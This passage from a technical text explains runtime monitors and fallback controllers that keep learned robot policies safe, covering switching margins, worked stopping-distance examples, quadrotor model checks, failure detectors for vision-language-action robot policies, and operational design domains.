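4. The learned controller gets control back once the state is inside the permitted set by some margin.

Without that margin, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Fisac and colleagues saw this chattering in the flight that began with untrained gains, while the quadrotor hovered at the edge of its safe set.

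The safety proof requires no assumptions about the learned controller, so the controller can be a network far too large to certify. But a delivery robot that keeps falling back to its brakes will not complete its deliveries.

### How early the switch must come

Let S be the set of states from which the fallback is certain to keep the robot safe. Let T be the longest possible time from a check that the robot passes to the moment when the fallback's commands take effect. T includes the interval between checks, the time needed to detect a problem and any lag in the motors. Finally, let R(x, T) be the set of all states that the robot can reach from x within T, whatever the learned controller commands. The learned controller may continue from x only if

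R(x, T) ⊆ S

The fallback might take over at any state in R(x, T), and its proof applies only to states in S, so every state in R(x, T) must be in S. Since S contains no forbidden states, this condition also keeps the robot safe until the switch. At the next check, either the condition holds again or the fallback takes over from a state where it can still keep the robot safe.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s, and its fallback is to brake at 4 m/s². Stopping takes v²/2a, or 0.5 m. If switching to the fallback takes 0.3 seconds, the robot travels another 0.6 m first, so the alarm must come at least 1.1 m from the wall. This assumes constant speed until braking starts. If the learned controller could still accelerate at 1 m/s² during the switch, the robot would need 1.3 m.

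On a slippery floor where the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², braking takes 2 m and the total stopping distance is 2.6 m. A robot that switches at 1.1 m then hits the wall at 1.7 m/s, even though the monitor and the switch worked as designed. Faster detection would not be enough, because braking alone takes 2 m. The fallback therefore also works only under certain conditions, in this case a minimum level of grip. For 1.1 m to be enough on both floors, the designer has to limit the speed to 1.2 m/s.

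If the monitor is meant to detect a change in the plant, both R and S have to be calculated for the changed plant. The fallback may also share a weakness with the learned controller. For example, if both rely on the same camera, dirt on the lens can disable both.

### What a monitor can check

The simplest check tests whether the state is inside a certified region, such as a level set of a Lyapunov function. It is fast, and an alarm means exactly that the state is outside the region, but it does not detect changes in the plant. For example, the pendulum with a 1.5 kg load falls from a tilt of 25°, even though that tilt is well inside the region certified for a 1 kg load. The check also fails if the state measurement is wrong.

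Another check compares the model's predicted next state x̂ with the measured state x and raises an alarm when ‖x − x̂‖ exceeds the error bound in the proof. This can detect a heavier load or a gust of wind, but only through its effect on the current motion. A robot driving at constant speed needs little grip, so its predictions may stay accurate on a slippery floor until it brakes. Accurate predictions at the robot's current position also do not rule out ice two metres ahead. The check also misses changes that do not affect the dynamics, such as a new obstacle that is not on the robot's map.

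For a policy that acts on camera images, a monitor can measure how far an image, or the network's internal features, lies from the training data. This can detect new lighting or an unfamiliar object without a model of the robot. It misses physical changes that the camera can't see, such as whether a closed box is empty or full. It also misses failures in familiar scenes, and it can raise an alarm about a harmless change. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a robot on only white and grey towels and tested it on one of another colour. The robot usually failed but could still succeed.

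### Checking the model in flight

Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor combines the first two checks. Their safety function V(x) is the smallest distance from the floor or ceiling that the aircraft can be sure of keeping under the worst permitted disturbance, so the safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. A second quantity, λ(x), is the probability that the model's true error at the current state lies within the assumed bound, given everything measured so far. The learned controller flies the aircraft only while

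V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀

where the designer chooses the threshold λ₀. Otherwise the fallback applies the thrust that increases V fastest against the worst permitted disturbance, which moves the aircraft away from the floor or ceiling.

For example, suppose earlier data gave an estimated error of 0 ± 2 m/s² at some state, with 95% probability. If new measurements shift the estimate to 1.5 m/s² without changing its uncertainty, the probability that the error is within the old bound drops to 69%. This is below a threshold λ₀ of 80%, so the fallback would take over, even in the middle of the safe set.

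The online check is useful because recalculating the safe set is slow. In one flight, the computer took about two seconds to calculate a new set from the first ten seconds of data. That set was too large because the data included too few states. The aircraft then measured errors close to the edge of the new bound, and the fallback intervened several times to keep it away from the floor. After the computer recalculated the set with 20 seconds of data, the aircraft resumed its low passes without further interventions of this kind.

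The crashes in the fan test described earlier happened without the online check. When the check was running, the monitor detected the mismatch as the aircraft descended into the airflow, and the fallback lifted the aircraft out. This happened again the next time the reference path led down into the airflow, and the aircraft never touched the floor.

The conditions favoured the monitor. The fan's effect grew gradually towards the floor, so the aircraft could measure the problem while it still had room to climb out of the airflow. A sudden downdraught just above the floor might have left no time to do so. The theoretical guarantee for this check is also only local. With probability at least λ(x), the fallback will not let V decrease at the current state. A guarantee for the whole flight would require the probability that the bound holds everywhere on some level set of V. Fisac and colleagues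 could approximate that probability at only about 25 points, and the computation was too slow to run in flight.

A safety margin can help even without such a check. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a throttle controller on a simulated F-16 whose only changing state variables were airspeed and engine power. A filter predicts the airspeed for each possible throttle setting, adds an error margin, and chooses a setting that should keep the speed within the required band. In the hardest test, which included a different aerodynamic model, delays and a sudden change of target speed, the controller met the requirement in 12 of 20 runs on its own and in 19 with the filter. With a simple limit on how fast the throttle could move instead, it met the requirement in 15, so the filter's advantage over that limit is uncertain.

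Beirami and Islam describe this as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift. However, they calibrated the margin to cover 70% of one-step errors in normal conditions, and the filter does not check during flight whether the margin is still large enough. The 19 successes are evidence that the controller worked in the new conditions, but the guarantee was not proven for those conditions.

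### Detecting failures of large robot policies

For vision-language-action models, there is usually no certified region or error bound to check, so researchers try to predict failure directly. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals. One is the distance of the network's last-layer features from their average in the training data, scaled by how much they normally vary in each direction. The other is how much consecutive plans differ where they overlap. A model typically plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again, so the unused end of the old plan covers the same period as the start of the new one. If the two keep differing, the robot is probably failing or about to fail.

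They tested this on real arms controlled by π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA, with many runs in deliberately unfamiliar conditions. The table gives the percentage of failed runs that each signal flagged, and the percentage of successful runs flagged by mistake when either signal could raise the alarm.

| Task | π0.5: novel features | π0.5: inconsistent plans | π0.5: either | π0.5: false alarms | X-VLA: either | X-VLA: false alarms |
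|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 3 | 82 | 82 | 14 | 52 | 0 |
| Drawer | 61 | 50 | 69 | 33 | 96 | 7 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 89 | 89 | 12 | 100 | 14 |
| Stacking | 53 | 35 | 66 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Mixer | 24 | 17 | 33 | 0 | 92 | 17 |

Checking for inconsistent plans detected jerky movement, while checking for novel features was better at detecting a robot that kept repeating the same failed action. Both checks can miss a robot that stops or doesn't follow its instruction, because its features look normal and its plans are consistent. Agia describes a monitor called Sentinel that addresses this by adding a vision-language model, which uses video of the robot to assess whether the task is progressing.

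The thresholds may explain some of the low detection rates. Seligmann and colleagues set each one by conformal prediction from 20 successful runs, aiming for 5% false alarms. With so few runs, the threshold is the largest of the 20 scores, so one unusual run can raise it enough that the detector misses most failures. The false-alarm rates are also rough estimates. The zero for π0.5 on stacking comes from only about 12 successful runs. The 33% on the drawer task comes from about 67 and is far above the 10% that two such thresholds should allow on average.

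A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 5% of successful runs, but if failures are rare, most of its alarms can still be false. On one group of simulated LIBERO-Plus tasks, the combined detector flagged 78% of π0.5's failures and 11% of its successes. Because π0.5 failed in about 12% of these runs, more than half of the alarms were false.

Requiring both signals reduces false alarms. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) raise an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's possible actions are widely spread. This rule still predicted 91% of failures in their tests. They recommend accepting either signal when a failure could injure someone or damage something expensive, because this raises the alarm earlier and misses fewer failures.

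### New tasks and missed failures

A detector may also fail to generalise. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the internal features of successful and failed runs, then tested it on tasks it had not seen. They measured the probability that the detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one, which is 50% for guessing. Across four simulated combinations of model and benchmark, one version of their detector averaged 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. A detector based on distances between features, like Seligmann and colleagues' but also using failed runs, fell from 80% to 67%. In one combination it fell from 88% to 53%, but in another it did slightly better than the trained network on new tasks.

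Training on failures requires the robot to fail first. Gu and colleagues collected 30 failed and 30 successful runs on each of 13 tasks in their real-robot test. Collecting failures would be harder to justify for a robot that handles knives or works beside people.

The calibration data determine which kind of error the threshold limits. Xu, Gu, Seligmann and their colleagues set thresholds from successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. Feldman and colleagues calibrate on failures marked by a person, which limits the share of failures that occur without a warning but not the number of false alarms. Both limits hold only if the runs in use resemble the calibration runs, which is doubtful in the conditions the monitor is meant to detect.

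### Whether the warning comes in time

The requirement R(x, T) ⊆ S depends on time in seconds and distance in metres, but researchers usually report detection time as a fraction of the run. An alarm halfway through a 60-second run is useful if the robot would drop a cup at 40 seconds, but too late if it dropped the cup at 20.

Average detection times can also mislead. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the average includes only failures the detector caught, so a detector that flags very few runs can appear fast, as can one that flags every run immediately. The study's ranking of detection times therefore leaves out methods that catch fewer than 40% of failures or wrongly flag more than 60% of successes. Seligmann and colleagues count a missed failure as detected at the end of the run, then combine detection time and alarm reliability in a single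 score, which cannot be converted into seconds.

Gu and colleagues come closer to measuring useful warning time. They marked by hand when each simulated failure happened or a person should have intervened, and report that their detector can raise the alarm early in a run, possibly before that moment. In the two real-robot failures they illustrate, however, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, when it could still call for help but was too late to save the object.

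The detector also adds to the delay T. Seligmann and colleagues' check for inconsistent plans averages over time to avoid reacting to ordinary replanning, so a sudden, lasting disagreement takes about seven planning rounds to have half its full effect on the score. The computation adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each round. In their tests, methods that compare 32 possible plans at every step were too slow to run in real time.

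A monitor could raise an alarm earlier if it predicted the effect of an action before the robot acted. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, train one network to recognise failure in the current image and another to predict how the proposed action will change the features the first network uses. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots. These predictions can still be wrong in conditions that neither network was trained on.

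### Writing the conditions down

Developers of automated vehicles specify in advance the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function. These conditions are called the operational design domain, a term from the SAE J3016 standard on driving automation. They can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and geographical area. For example, a developer might restrict a system to motorways in daylight, at up to 60 km/h and without heavy rain.

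When the car is about to leave this domain, some systems prompt the driver to take over, while others bring the car to a safe stop themselves. A car at 60 km/h travels 167 m in the ten seconds a driver might need to take over. As in the stopping example, the system therefore has to detect the end of its domain well in advance or keep driving safely beyond it.

A self-driving car's operational design domain states the conditions in which the car is meant to work, but doesn't guarantee that it will work in them. The conditions are useful only if the car can check them. It can use a map and a position sensor to establish that it is on a motorway, but to check a condition like "no heavy rain" it needs a measurable limit on rainfall and a sensor that still works in rain.

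For a learned policy, it is also hard to know which conditions to list. A developer might describe a household robot's domain as "folds towels on a table in a well-lit room", but Xu and colleagues' robot could be inside that domain and still fail because of the towel's colour. The developer might also not think to list the exact camera position, which mattered in the LIBERO-Plus tests. Checking each condition separately is not enough, because changes can do more harm in combination.

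A novelty monitor can respond to conditions that nobody listed, but its alarm does not identify what has changed or whether the change matters. Developers can investigate alarms and failures and add what they learn to the written domain, for example "white or grey towels only". The list grows with experience, but it still leaves out any condition the robot has not yet met or the monitor has missed.
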